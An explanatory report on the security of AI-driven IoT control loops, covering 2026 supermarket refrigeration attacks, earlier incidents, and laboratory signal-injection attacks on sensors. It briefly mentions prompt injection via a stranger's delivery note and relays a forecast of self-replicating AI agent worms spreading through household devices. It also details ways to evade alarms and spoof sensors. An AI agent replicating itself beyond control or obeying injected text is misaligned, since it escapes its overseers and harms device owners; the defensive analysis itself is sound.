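# Securing AI-driven Internet of Things systems against tampering and self-defeating actions

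## What is an AI-driven IoT system, and where can it be tampered with?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that sense or act on their surroundings and exchange data over a network, from thermostats and door locks to pumps and factory robots. Definitions vary. *IoT Definitions* (2023), a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes one that also appears in the US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020. It defines an IoT device as having at least one transducer (a sensor, or an actuator that moves or switches something) and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Few devices do much by themselves, so NIST also defines an IoT *product* as the device plus whatever else it needs beyond basic operation, often a gateway, a phone app or a cloud service. In April, NIST (2026) extended its security advice for manufacturers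 from the device to the full product.

An IoT system is AI-driven when a model trained on data, or an agent built on a language model, makes at least some of the decisions about what the equipment does. Many connected systems are not AI-driven. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which uses "operational technology" to mean programmable systems that interact with the physical world, describes a plain monitoring system in which sensor values go to a station where a person analyses them. For instance, staff might see a high temperature in a server room and switch on extra cooling. If no person analyses the values, a wrong reading can directly affect what a motor does.

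### Once round the loop

Equipment that runs unattended works in a repeating cycle, the sensor-actuator loop: it measures, decides, acts, and measures the result. A refrigerated room in a shop shows the steps with simple numbers. The room is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real store. The goods inside should stay at 4°C, which makes 4°C the setpoint, the value that the controller has to hold. Outside it is 20°C. Heat leaks in and a compressor removes it, so that each minute the air temperature T changes by

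0.02 × (20 − T) − 0.8 × d

where d is the share of time the compressor runs, from 0 (off) to 1 (running without a break). At 4°C the leak adds 0.02 × 16 = 0.32°C a minute. To hold the room there, the compressor must take away exactly as much, so 0.8 × d = 0.32 and d = 0.40.

Now suppose that someone has left the door open and the air has warmed to 6°C. The sensor turns the temperature into a number. A gateway, a small computer on the site that links local devices to wider networks, passes the number to the controller, the part that turns readings into commands. This particular controller follows one rule:

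d = 0.40 + 0.1 × (reading − 4), never below 0 or above 1

For a reading of 6, the rule gives 0.60, which goes as a command to the actuator, here the switch that runs the compressor. Over the next minute, the leak adds 0.28°C, the compressor removes 0.48°C, and the air cools to 5.8°C. The new reading is 5.8, the next command is 0.58, and a minute later the air is at 5.62°C. Each pass through the loop removes a tenth of the remaining error. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* has the same parts and the same final step, in which the changed process produces new sensor signals.

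NIST calls this arrangement a closed loop, because the output affects the input. An open-loop controller only applies established settings. If it is 25°C outside and the compressor stays at 0.40, the cold room warms to 9°C, whereas with the rule above it settles at 5°C, because the rising reading raises the command. But the controller responds to any reading it receives, true or false, so the feedback that corrects for warm weather also makes it act on false readings.

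Loops can also be nested. NIST describes cascades in which one loop supplies the setpoint of the next. In the cold room, an outer loop might calculate the setpoint every hour from the delivery schedule, while the inner loop calculates d every minute.

### Three kinds of controller

The rule above is the simplest kind of controller, one with fixed rules. A person wrote it, anyone can read it, and the same sensor reading always produces the same command. Much of the older automation in factories works this way, as do some safety systems, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the US and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies.

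A learned policy is a function from observations to actions that is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. For the cold room, it might take in the temperature, the hour, the price of electricity and the number of door openings, and return d. It could learn to cool the room slightly more at night, when power is cheap. Nobody has written down what it will do at 6°C on a busy Saturday, and the practical way to find out is to run it.

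A system can learn such a policy through reinforcement learning, which means improving by trial and error. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, point out that most of these systems train in simulation, and that no simulation exactly matches the real plant. A robotic arm that works in simulation may misjudge its grip on the factory floor. In the cold room, suppose the simulator assumed a leak of 0.02, but a worn door seal makes the true figure 0.03. Holding 4°C now takes d = 0.60, and a policy that had only learned to run at 0.40 would leave the goods at 9.3°C.

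A language-model agent works from text as well as numbers and acts through tools, such as a function that changes a setpoint. If a shop manager types that fish is coming at six, the agent might look up the delivery note and lower the setpoint an hour beforehand. Such an agent is convenient but harder to predict. CISA and ASD's ACSC explain that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can produce different responses. The models can also produce plausible but false information. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

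One installation may well contain all three. An agent picks the setpoint, a learned policy picks d, and a few fixed rules on the compressor's circuit board enforce limits such as a minimum rest between starts.

### On the device, at the edge and in the cloud

A controller can run in several places, usually classified by distance from the equipment. Edge computing happens on the device itself or on a gateway at the same site, while cloud computing happens in remote data centres that serve many sites. Some writers add a middle layer, which Chigullapally and colleagues call fog computing and describe as handling urgent work locally and passing the rest on. NIST uses an industry consortium's three-tier model (edge, platform and enterprise) and cautions that the edge is a logical layer, not a true physical division. Exactly where the edge ends depends on the installation.

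The cold room's system could plausibly be divided among the device, the gateway and the cloud. The thermometer and the compressor's fixed limits are on the device. The gateway runs the learned policy, often in a smaller form because gateways have little memory and power. The cloud stores the history of hundreds of rooms, trains new versions of the policy, sends them out as updates, and hosts the language-model agent.

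Where the control can run depends heavily on how much delay the process tolerates. NIST gives cycle times for control loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. The cold room is at the slow end. With the compressor off, air at 4°C warms by 0.32°C in the first minute and takes about 14 minutes to reach 8°C, so it would warm by less than 0.03°C during a five-second wait for an answer from a data centre. A robot arm working beside a person could not wait that long, so its moment-to-moment control has to run nearby.

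Operators' current practice also varies with the kind of controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the Purdue model, a standard scheme that ranks industrial systems from level 0 (sensors and actuators) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). They place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies or to keep a machine in a known safe state. The agencies typically place language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. An agent with authority over a setpoint therefore goes beyond what the agencies regard as typical.

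Each place tends to have a different custodian. A manufacturer made the thermometer, a refrigeration contractor may look after the gateway, and a software vendor runs the cloud service. Cherappa, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud* that trust in such systems is fragmented in this way, and that what needs protection now includes models, calibration values and updates as well as devices and network keys.

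### Seven points on the loop

A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeat this standard definition in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*. Seven such points on the sensor-actuator loop affect what the equipment does.

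Suppose tampering keeps a cold room at 10°C. By the formula, the room stays at that temperature when the compressor share is 0.02 × 10 / 0.8 = 0.25. Given a true reading of 10°C, the fixed rule would call for the full share, 0.40 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.00. The tampering must therefore reduce the share from 1.00 to 0.25 somewhere between the air and the compressor. A false reading of 2.5°C would do this, because the rule would then call for 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Tampering at the other points could have the same effect.

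| Point on the loop | What somebody alters | The cold room at 10°C |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The conditions right at the sensor | A pocket of air at 2.5°C surrounds the thermometer, which measures it correctly |
| Sensor hardware | The conversion of temperature into a number | The air at the thermometer is at 10°C, but its output is 2.5 |
| Message | The number on its way to the controller | The thermometer sends 10 and the controller receives 2.5 |
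| Training data | The examples from which a policy learns | The reading of 10 arrives intact, and the policy has learned to answer it with 0.25 |
| Model | The trained policy itself | Another model has replaced the sound one and returns 0.25 |
| Instruction | The setpoint, or the text that tells an agent what to do | The setpoint is 10, and the controller holds it accurately |
| Command | The order on its way to the compressor | The controller sends 1.00 and the compressor receives 0.25 |

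These points vary with the controller. A fixed rule has no training data to corrupt, but a learned policy can be tampered with through its training data or its model. With a language-model agent, the instruction is no longer limited to one number and can be any text that reaches the model, including a delivery note written by a stranger. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model mistakes data for an instruction.

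The points also differ in how soon and how widely tampering takes effect. A change to a message takes effect within a minute and in one room. Corrupted training data may have no visible effect for months, until somebody installs the model trained on it. Cherappa and colleagues note that if the training happens in the cloud, the fault can then spread through the whole fleet.

An attacker may use two points at once. NIST's list of operational technology incidents includes both unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds and inaccurate information sent to operators. The inaccurate information can hide the unauthorised changes. In the cold room, the compressor would be at 0.25 while the display in the manager's office showed a steady 4°C.

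### Why an authentic command can still be wrong

A common protection for messages is a cryptographic signature, a code that only the genuine sender can produce and that stops matching if anyone changes the content. It works well against the tampering in the third and last rows of the table, provided the attacker does not hold the sender's key, but it does nothing against the tampering in the first row. There, the thermometer did measure 2.5°C and did send the message, so the signature is valid even though the controller's value for the room temperature is off by 7.5°C. An attacker can thus break what Cherappa and colleagues call decision integrity (the decision that follows is sound) without breaking channel integrity (the data arrived unaltered, from the right source).

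Tampering means that somebody deliberately alters one of the seven points. A self-defeating action, which doesn't require an attacker, is an authorised, correctly executed action that works against the system's purpose. It can occur even when every reading is true and every component works as its maker intended.

Defrosting is an example. Ice builds up on the cooling coil, so refrigeration equipment stops cooling from time to time to let the coil warm, which the model represents as d = 0. A ten-minute stop that begins at 1°C leaves the room at 4.5°C, which does little harm. The same stop beginning at 7°C, just after staff have loaded a warm delivery, leaves it at 9.4°C, even without counting the heat that defrosting adds. The two commands can be identical, with the same sender, permission and valid signature. The second is wrong because of the state of the room, which neither authentication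 nor authorisation covers. Attackers can also misuse defrosting, as they did in October 2026 when they set off prolonged defrost cycles in French supermarkets, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*, but a badly set timer can cause a defrost at the wrong moment without any attacker.

The literature has no settled category for this second kind of failure. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, divides the stressors that degrade IoT systems into adversarial ones, which malicious agents cause on purpose; environmental or operational ones, such as sensor drift and drained batteries; and hybrids of the two. The ill-timed defrost does not fit well into any of these, because nobody meant harm and nothing broke. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about a closer case, model drift, in which a change in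 the production process makes a model less accurate, but the defrost timer is as accurate as when it was installed.

When a cold room has warmed up, it is hard to tell from the equipment alone whether the cause was tampering or a self-defeating action. The air warms from 4°C to 11.3°C after thirty minutes without cooling, whether an intruder or a schedule stopped the compressor, and the compressor's record is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know who or what issued the command, which readings and instructions the controller had at that moment, and whether those readings were accurate.

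## What has happened when connected control systems were attacked?

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, refrigeration equipment in hundreds of French supermarkets began heating food because attackers had changed the settings of its controllers over the internet. CERT-FR, France's computer emergency response team, published the fullest official account, *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), on 9 November. The report gives the joint findings of five French services, including ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and calls the attack unprecedented in scale and aggressiveness.

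France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that the attack hit about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*. CERT-FR also counts about 700 sites, mostly in large chains such as Intermarché, Carrefour and Leclerc, and adds several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food factories. Counts for individual chains are less certain. Coopérative U reported more than 100 affected stores on the first day, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), but Hindustan Times later put the number at 80.

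### How a refrigerator reaches 50°C

According to CERT-FR, the attackers set the defrost parameters to high temperatures. Stopping the compressor alone could not have had the same effect. In the cold room from the previous section, the air never gets warmer than the 20°C outside when d = 0. Defrosting, however, often uses a heater, which the controller normally switches off after a short time or at a modest temperature.

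Suppose that the heater adds 0.6°C a minute and nothing switches it off. The air temperature then changes each minute by

0.02 × (20 − T) + 0.6

and climbs towards 50°C, where the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it (0.02 × 30 = 0.6). Starting from 4°C, the air passes 8°C within five minutes and 20°C within 22. With the compressor merely off, it took 14 minutes to reach 8°C. The heater, the sensor and the controller all work correctly throughout. Of the seven points on the loop, the attackers altered the instruction.

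Reported temperatures vary widely, partly because some are settings and others are measurements. Several outlets gave 50°C. The Business Times reported that a store manager in Normandy found freezers at 40°C and a ventilator in the fish room at 70°C, and Gulf News' *French retailers forced to discard fresh, frozen food after refrigeration systems hacked* cites a reading of 80°C at another store. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* reports that attackers near Bordeaux changed a freezer's setting from −22°C to 150°C, though the freezer may never have got that hot.

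The heat damaged more than the food, and CERT-FR counts at least 15 fires. According to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, the cold room at an Intermarché in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers. The manager thought the attack had begun at about 11 pm, but nobody at the store knew of it until 4 am, when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded. The Normandy manager learned of the problem from monitoring teams, who had seen irregular temperatures that morning, so at his store, at least, the readings were evidently still good enough to reveal the fault.

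The five-hour delay at Gradignan may have been part of the plan. The attackers also changed alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff would not notice for hours, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Sekoia. In the cold room, an alarm set at 8°C would sound within five minutes, but one raised to 60°C would never sound, even though the thermometer remained accurate.

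Losses ranged from 3,000 euros of goods at a store in Normandy to a combined 270,000 euros at two supermarkets in Haguenau, in Alsace. Infosecurity Magazine takes the Haguenau figure from the broadcaster BFMTV. Intermarché's chief executive expected losses of "tens of millions of euros nationwide", and *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques*, in Techniques de l'Ingénieur, later put the food losses at several tens of millions. None of these estimates comes from a published audit.

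### How the attackers got in

ANSSI found compromised remote controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, the American manufacturer Copeland, and Copeland's Italian brand Dixell. Its statement, in Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération*, lists Danfoss's AK-SM and AK-SC series and the xweb systems from Copeland and Dixell. Danfoss specifically named the AK-SM800 and the AK-SC355, and said that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received software or security updates.

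Early explanations therefore centred on outdated software. A person close to the prime minister told Agence France-Presse on the first day that ANSSI had identified a vulnerability in a Danish company's product. But Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, later told a Senate committee that the attackers had not used the flaws researchers had already published. He blamed basic failings, starting with weak passwords and refrigeration equipment exposed directly to the internet, as Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire* reports. ANSSI has advised against such exposure since 2014 but cannot force supermarkets to comply, according to Laurence's *Cyberattaque des frigos*.

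If Strubel is right, newer software alone would not have prevented the attack, because an update does not necessarily replace a weak password. This affects how useful a legal duty on manufacturers to supply updates would be. However, Strubel did not rule out an unpublished flaw. Sekoia's honeypots, decoy systems that imitate real equipment to attract attackers, recorded a new exploit against Danfoss controllers, though IntelFusions does not establish that anyone used it on the supermarkets.

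Sekoia counted more than 2,700 Danfoss systems reachable from the internet on 11 October, about 1,700 of them in France. Roughly half of the French ones had gone offline by the following afternoon. According to Infosecurity Magazine, supermarkets generally connect their refrigerators because European rules require timestamped temperature records and an alarm for abnormal rises, and because the connection lets contractors make repairs remotely. The connection that operators needed for food safety monitoring therefore also gave attackers a way to send false instructions.

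According to The Indian Express' *How hackers overheated French supermarket fridges*, CERT-FR's immediate advice was to disconnect the equipment, check or reset its settings, and reconnect it only through a protected network or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for authorised users. Checking or resetting the settings matters because an altered defrost setting stays in the controller after the attacker loses access.

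### Who did it

The French services attribute the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, also known by its online persona CyberAv3ngers. CERT-FR lists four pieces of evidence:

- The attackers used the same infrastructure, during the same period, to scan industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, with techniques that the unit has used since at least April 2026.
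- They searched for targets with FOFA, a scanning tool that the unit habitually uses.
- CyberbanNews, an outlet associated with the unit, publicised the attack from 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attack infrastructure.

The shared infrastructure is probably the strongest of these pieces of evidence. Other groups can use the same scanning tool, an outlet can publicise an attack that somebody else carried out, and traces of a language are fairly easy to plant. The services themselves describe the evidence as a body of indications. They also link the attack to simultaneous tampering with Schneider Electric devices at small French hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

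Iran rejects the accusation as "baseless and hostile", according to Information Age's *Routers, home appliances at risk after fridge hacks, warns EU*. On 9 November, the Paris prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation and asked for international arrest warrants (Boero, 2026, *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C*), but no court has tested the evidence.

### The November attacks

Three weeks after the French attack, on the night of 1 to 2 November, refrigerators began heating up in other countries. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) lists Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, the Netherlands, Ireland, Estonia and Portugal. It also lists later reports from Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania, and attempted attacks on British meat-processing plants. Totals differ between sources because reports kept arriving and some retailers confirmed a fault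 without calling it an attack.

Far fewer stores were affected in each of the other countries than in France. About 40 Delhaize supermarkets in Belgium and Luxembourg had problems, and one Belgian store estimated that it had lost produce worth 100,000 euros, according to NDTV Profit's *Supermarket Freezers Set To 50°C In Cyber-Attack Across Europe*. Thirteen stores in Ireland, seven in Portugal and six of about 800 Coop stores in Sweden also reported problems. In France, somebody reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of the national blood service before staff intervened. The service reported no effect on blood supplies.

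The attacks in Belgium and Estonia appear to have used the same method. Wallstreet-online's *50 Grad im Kühlschrank?* reports that Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration company, said someone had remotely put the units into defrost mode and that the company had begun sending out technicians at one in the morning. In Estonia, the attackers entered the control computer of an older Danfoss system that nobody had updated.

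After the October attack, Sabcobel began securing its customers' installations, and by 2 November about 10% remained unfixed. Some of those were in the shops that the attackers hit, according to Khaleej Times' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026). This is consistent with the repairs having worked, but it isn't strong evidence, because Sabcobel is describing its own work and did not say how many of the affected units it had already secured.

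It is less clear who carried out this second wave. Belgium's interior minister said on 12 November that reliable evidence pointed to Iran but did not formally attribute the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Belgium says evidence points at Iran over fridge cyberattacks*. On 25 November, The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reported that nobody had yet formally blamed a group for the attacks outside France. The similar method does not prove that the same group was responsible, because any other group could by then have copied it from the French case.

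### Claroty's demonstration: no cooling, normal display

In August 2026, two months before the French attack, researchers demonstrated a less visible way to spoil food. Team82, the research group of the industrial security company Claroty, presented its work on the Danfoss AK-SM 800A, a supervisory controller that coordinates the smaller controllers on individual refrigerators, at the DEF CON hacker conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker who compromised the controller could disable cooling while falsifying the temperature readings.

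The researchers thus attacked the control loop at two points at once, and the false readings hid the loss of cooling. A manager who checked the falsified temperature record the next morning would have no reason to discard the fish.

This could be more dangerous than what happened in France. A shop will throw away food that has spent the night at 50°C in a flooded room, so it loses money but customers are unlikely to eat the food. Food that has warmed to 11°C and cooled again before opening time may well look normal. The attackers in France took a step towards concealing the attack by changing the alarm thresholds, but accounts of the attack describe no falsified temperatures.

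No evidence links Claroty's findings to the attack, and Strubel's testimony counts against a link. The AK-SM 800A was a current model, whereas Danfoss attributed most of the damage to older equipment, and Hindustan Times described the model as unconnected with the French incident. According to Cooling Post, Danfoss had also released firmware in August 2025 to fix the flaws. The same researchers found weaknesses in Copeland's XWEB Pro, which Food & Drink Business describes as another widely used supervisory controller, and Copeland has also issued a fix. The demonstration shows that these controllers could mislead the people who rely on them, but not how often anyone has tried to make them do so.

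### Heating in Lviv and a dam in Norway

Other kinds of equipment had been attacked before the French case. In January 2024, attackers cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, during sub-zero weather. The industrial security company Dragos described the case that July in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*. FrostyGoop is a program that reads and changes values in industrial controllers through Modbus, an old and widely used protocol that in its basic form does not check who is sending a command.

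In Lviv, the attackers probably entered the heating company's network through an internet-facing router. They sent Modbus commands to the heating controllers, which then produced inaccurate measurements and malfunctioned. Repairs took almost two days. This case is closer to a false reading than the French one, although the attackers caused the error with commands, without touching a thermometer. They also installed an older version of the controllers' firmware that lacked monitoring functions, so the operators could no longer see what the equipment was doing, though residents would still have felt the failure in their homes.

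In April 2025, somebody fully opened a valve at a dam on Risevatnet, a small lake in western Norway. For about four hours, the dam released roughly 500 litres a second more than the required minimum, until staff noticed and stopped it. Nobody was hurt, because the river could carry far more. The Norwegian trade journal Energiteknikk reported that the valve's control panel was accessible over the internet and that the owner suspected a weak password. In August 2025, the head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

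| Case | Point on the loop | Physical effect | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Instruction: defrost settings and alarm thresholds | Refrigerators heated their contents | Monitoring teams at one store, a delivery driver at another |
| Other European stores, November 2026 | Instruction: defrost mode | Refrigerators heated their contents | Rising temperatures during the night |
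| Claroty's demonstration, August 2026 | Instruction or command, plus the displayed reading | Cooling stopped | A test, designed so that the display would look normal |
| Lviv, January 2024 | Values in the controllers, plus the firmware | Heating failed | Probably through the loss of heat itself |
| Risevatnet, April 2025 | Instruction: valve position | Extra water flowed out | Staff, after about four hours |

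Physical effects played an important part in how people discovered the real attacks. In none of the accounts did software detect the attack by checking whether the process was behaving plausibly. Such a check could have been simple. Something is wrong if a cold room is 20°C warmer than its normal setpoint, whatever the current settings are. A hard-wired limit on the heater would have acted even if nobody had noticed the problem.

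### Did AI play any part?

There is no evidence that AI played a part in these attacks, either in the attackers' tools or in the equipment they attacked. CERT-FR describes a scanning tool, an ordinary industrial protocol, and scripts for finding and controlling industrial devices, and doesn't mention AI. A technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change each second, which suggests automation, but a short conventional script can do that. Dragos describes FrostyGoop as a program that an operator supplies with addresses and commands. Refrigeration systems of the type attacked are often 10 to 15 years old, according to a security executive whom The Business Times interviewed, and nothing in the reports suggests that a learned policy controlled the refrigerators.

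AI could nevertheless have made the work easier. Information Age reports that Claroty said that, with a common AI tool, it needed less than 30 minutes to exploit the flaws it had found. This is a security company's claim about its own test, and the attackers apparently used a simpler route.

These cases therefore give little direct information about attacks on learned controllers, but they show what an attacker can achieve without such attacks. Someone who can open the settings page can warm a cold room by typing a higher setpoint, whereas deceiving the sensor means keeping its reading false, perhaps by cooling the air around the thermometer in each shop. Changing the setpoint requires no knowledge of the controller's rule or training data, and it works equally well whether the controller uses a fixed rule or a learned policy, since both regulate to the setpoint they receive. A script can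 also repeat the change at hundreds of stores overnight, which explains why Amir Preminger, Claroty's chief technology officer, could call the French attack unsophisticated but still consider it deliberate and carefully aimed.

An operator with limited money should therefore close the exposed settings page before buying protection against manipulated training data. Preminger recommends keeping critical devices off the public internet, dividing networks into separate segments and listing who can reach each device. He also warns that patching alone doesn't make an exposed device safe.

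Subtler attacks may still happen and matter, because the public record favours attacks that people notice. A supermarket whose refrigerators catch fire calls the police, but one whose cold room has run three degrees too warm for a month may just blame an old door seal. An attack that keeps every reading within its normal range might never be recorded. Attackers also adapt. If operators secure the settings page with a password, attackers can still target the sensors, the training data and the documents that a language-model agent reads.

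Preparation can be visible some time before an attack. In April 2026, the French services saw Shahid Kaveh scanning Schneider Electric systems on a large scale, notably in France. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports similar probing of refrigeration systems. Watching for scans may thus give defenders some warning of crude mass attacks, but it gives them none of a poisoned delivery note.

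### A forecast about self-spreading agents

People have to work to find and break into badly protected devices, which has so far put some limit on how many they attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in October 2026 that AI agents might remove this limit. It expects "AI worms", agents that copy themselves between devices without human help, to become able to spread through household equipment such as televisions and ovens. The company thinks this may be only months away if models keep improving at their current pace, according to *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV*, a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times.

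Ordinary worms have spread between computers for decades. Connected household devices have long been insecure too, but they differ from one another, and breaking into each kind takes work for a small reward. Anthropic argues that an AI agent may be much more willing than a human attacker to do that work. Anthropic expects the spread to be slow at first, over days, and to speed up as household electronics become more powerful and models need less computing power.

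The company's claims about what it has seen are more limited. It reports "signs of life" and says that agents are becoming increasingly capable of the individual steps in replication, but that no full rogue replicator exists yet. The article gives no success rates for those steps, and completing them separately is easier than completing them all in a row. If an agent had a 70% chance at each of five independent steps, it would complete all five only about 17% of the time. However, a worm can make many attempts, so it might spread even with a low success rate if each copy produced more than one successor on average.

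The article compares the scenario with the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by swarms of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. That attack showed that agents can break into a real organisation's systems, but sustained replication on cheap household hardware remains a prediction.

The worms in this forecast would also differ from the attacks in France because they would use a device mainly for its computing power and to reach other devices. Changing a refrigerator's temperature would serve neither purpose. An infected thermostat might keep regulating a room correctly for months, so the physical signs that exposed the attacks in France and Norway would be missing.

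## How can a sensor be made to report something false from outside?

The attackers in France, Ukraine and Norway reached their targets over a network. Someone without network access can falsify a reading by directing sound, light or radio waves at the sensor, which researchers call signal injection. Signing the sensor's messages does not prevent this. Most of the evidence for signal injection comes from laboratories.

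### From a temperature to a number

A measurement passes through several parts before it reaches the controller. Suppose the cold room's thermometer uses a thermistor, a piece of metal oxide whose electrical resistance falls as it warms. The thermistor is the transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one. Its signal is weak, so an amplifier enlarges it. A filter removes rapid fluctuations, such as interference from the mains supply. Finally, an analogue-to-digital converter samples the voltage at regular intervals and turns each sample into a number.

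Engineers build each part of a sensor for a certain range of signals, but the parts also respond to others. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of published attacks for the NDSS security conference of February 2026, divides these unintended responses into two classes, according to the signal that causes them. An out-of-range signal is the right kind but has the wrong strength or frequency, such as ultrasound, which a microphone built for audible sound can pick up. A cross-field signal is the wrong kind, such as a laser beam that moves a microphone's membrane.

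According to Xiao and colleagues, manufacturers test sensors mainly for accuracy, using the signals the sensors are supposed to measure, and datasheets usually don't mention how they respond to other signals. Electromagnetic compatibility tests do expose devices to radio interference, but only in limited frequency ranges.

### Five physical effects

Saturation occurs when a signal exceeds what a part can handle. For example, an amplifier might output at most 5 volts. The true signal is 4 volts, and interference pushes it alternately to 2 and 6. Without the 5-volt limit, a later stage that smooths the signal would average these to 4 and remove the interference. But the amplifier cuts the 6 down to 5, so smoothing produces a steady false value of 3.5. Strong light can similarly drive an optical sensor to its maximum output.

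Nonlinearity means that a part's output isn't exactly proportional to its input. An amplifier should turn an input x into a × x, but a real one adds a small squared term, b × x². If the interference is a wave of strength A and frequency f, so that x = A cos(2πft), the squared term is

b × x² = b × A²/2 + (b × A²/2) × cos(4πft)

The second part oscillates faster than the original wave, and a filter can remove it. The first part is constant, so no later filter can remove it without also removing the nearly constant temperature signal. Engineers call this effect rectification. Because the false shift depends on A², it is proportional to the power of the interference, and an attacker can adjust it by changing that power.

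Resonance can cause false readings in sensors with moving parts. The accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones and drones contain a microscopic mass on springs, which moves when the device does. Sound at the springs' natural frequency can also shake the mass, much as small, well-timed pushes move a swing, and the sensor then reports motion while the device is still.

Wires can act as unintended antennas. They pick up radio waves best when they are about a quarter of a wavelength long, so a 10 cm wire responds most strongly to waves about 40 cm long. The cable between a thermometer's probe and its circuit board is therefore a likely entry point for interference. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ordinary radio interference rarely affects microscopic mechanical sensors because their internal structures are far too small to receive it.

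Aliasing arises in the sampling. If a converter takes fs samples a second, a wave of frequency f appears in the numbers as a wave of frequency

|f − k × fs|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/fs

With 1,000 samples a second and a wave of 10,002 Hz (cycles a second), k is 10 and the apparent frequency is |10,002 − 10 × 1,000| = 2 Hz. Between samples, the wave completes 10.002 cycles. The converter doesn't record the ten full cycles, so each sample is only 0.002 of a cycle further on than the last. After 500 samples, or half a second, the recorded values have gone through one complete cycle. A wave of exactly 10,000 Hz would give the same value at every sample and look like a constant. Real filters weaken signals above 500 Hz before sampling but don't remove them completely, so a strong signal can get through.

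Attacks often combine these effects. Resonance alone produces a rapid oscillation that averages to zero, which is of limited use to an attacker. *Siren Song* (2025), which tested sound against the motion sensors in virtual-reality and similar headsets, describes how flaws in sampling can turn the oscillation into a slow false signal and how an insecure amplifier can turn it into a constant one.

### Experiments with light, radio waves and sound

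Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded voice and aimed it at the microphones of 17 voice-controlled products, all of which accepted the commands at some distance. The light moved the microphone's membrane and also created a current in the chip behind it. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped the current, but the membrane still responded to the light.

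A laser no stronger than a legal laser pointer controlled some smart speakers from 110 m, the full length of the test corridor, and a voice-controlled thermostat from 70 m. It also controlled a speaker from a bell tower 75 m away, through a closed double-glazed window. The cheapest setup used laser pointers at $18 for three, a driver circuit for about $300 and a $30 amplifier, but the longest distances also required a telephoto lens. Xiao and colleagues give the attack's range as 25 m, which doesn't match the original results.

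In the experiment closest to the cold room, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Trick or Heat?*, 2019) used radio waves and rectification to shift the readings of temperature sensors, with a transmitter of at most 4 watts. Their main target was an infant incubator. From 1.9 m away, they made its skin sensor read too low, and the incubator heated its cabin to 38.5°C in under ten minutes. From 1 m away, they made the sensor read too high, and the cabin cooled to 29°C.

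No alarm sounded in either case. One alarm compares the skin reading with the preset value and sounds if they differ by more than 1°C, but an attacker who increases the power slowly can keep the false reading within that margin while the controller adjusts the heat. A second alarm sounds only above 38.5°C, and no alarm warns of a cold cabin.

Other equipment varied greatly in susceptibility. From half a metre away, an attacker could change the reading on a thermometer of a type used to monitor vaccines from 26°C to 49°C, or down to 20°C. A metal-clad laboratory refrigerator was much less susceptible. Its reading fell by at most 3.3°C at 10 cm, and the effect was under half a degree beyond 60 cm.

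Tu and colleagues calculated the longest distances in this study rather than measuring them. They define the maximum distance as the farthest point at which the reading still moves by 0.5°C, and for several devices that point lay outside their room. One cheap controller read 32.9°C too high at 2 m. In open space the shift should fall with the square of the distance, reaching 0.5°C at 2 × √(32.9/0.5) = 16.2 m, the figure they report. *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (2025), which builds on their findings, nevertheless describes an effect at up to 16 m as demonstrated. The inverse-square rule is only approximate indoors. The incubator's reading rose by 8.5°C at 1 m and by 4.2°C at 2 m, a fall of about half rather than the three quarters expected under the rule.

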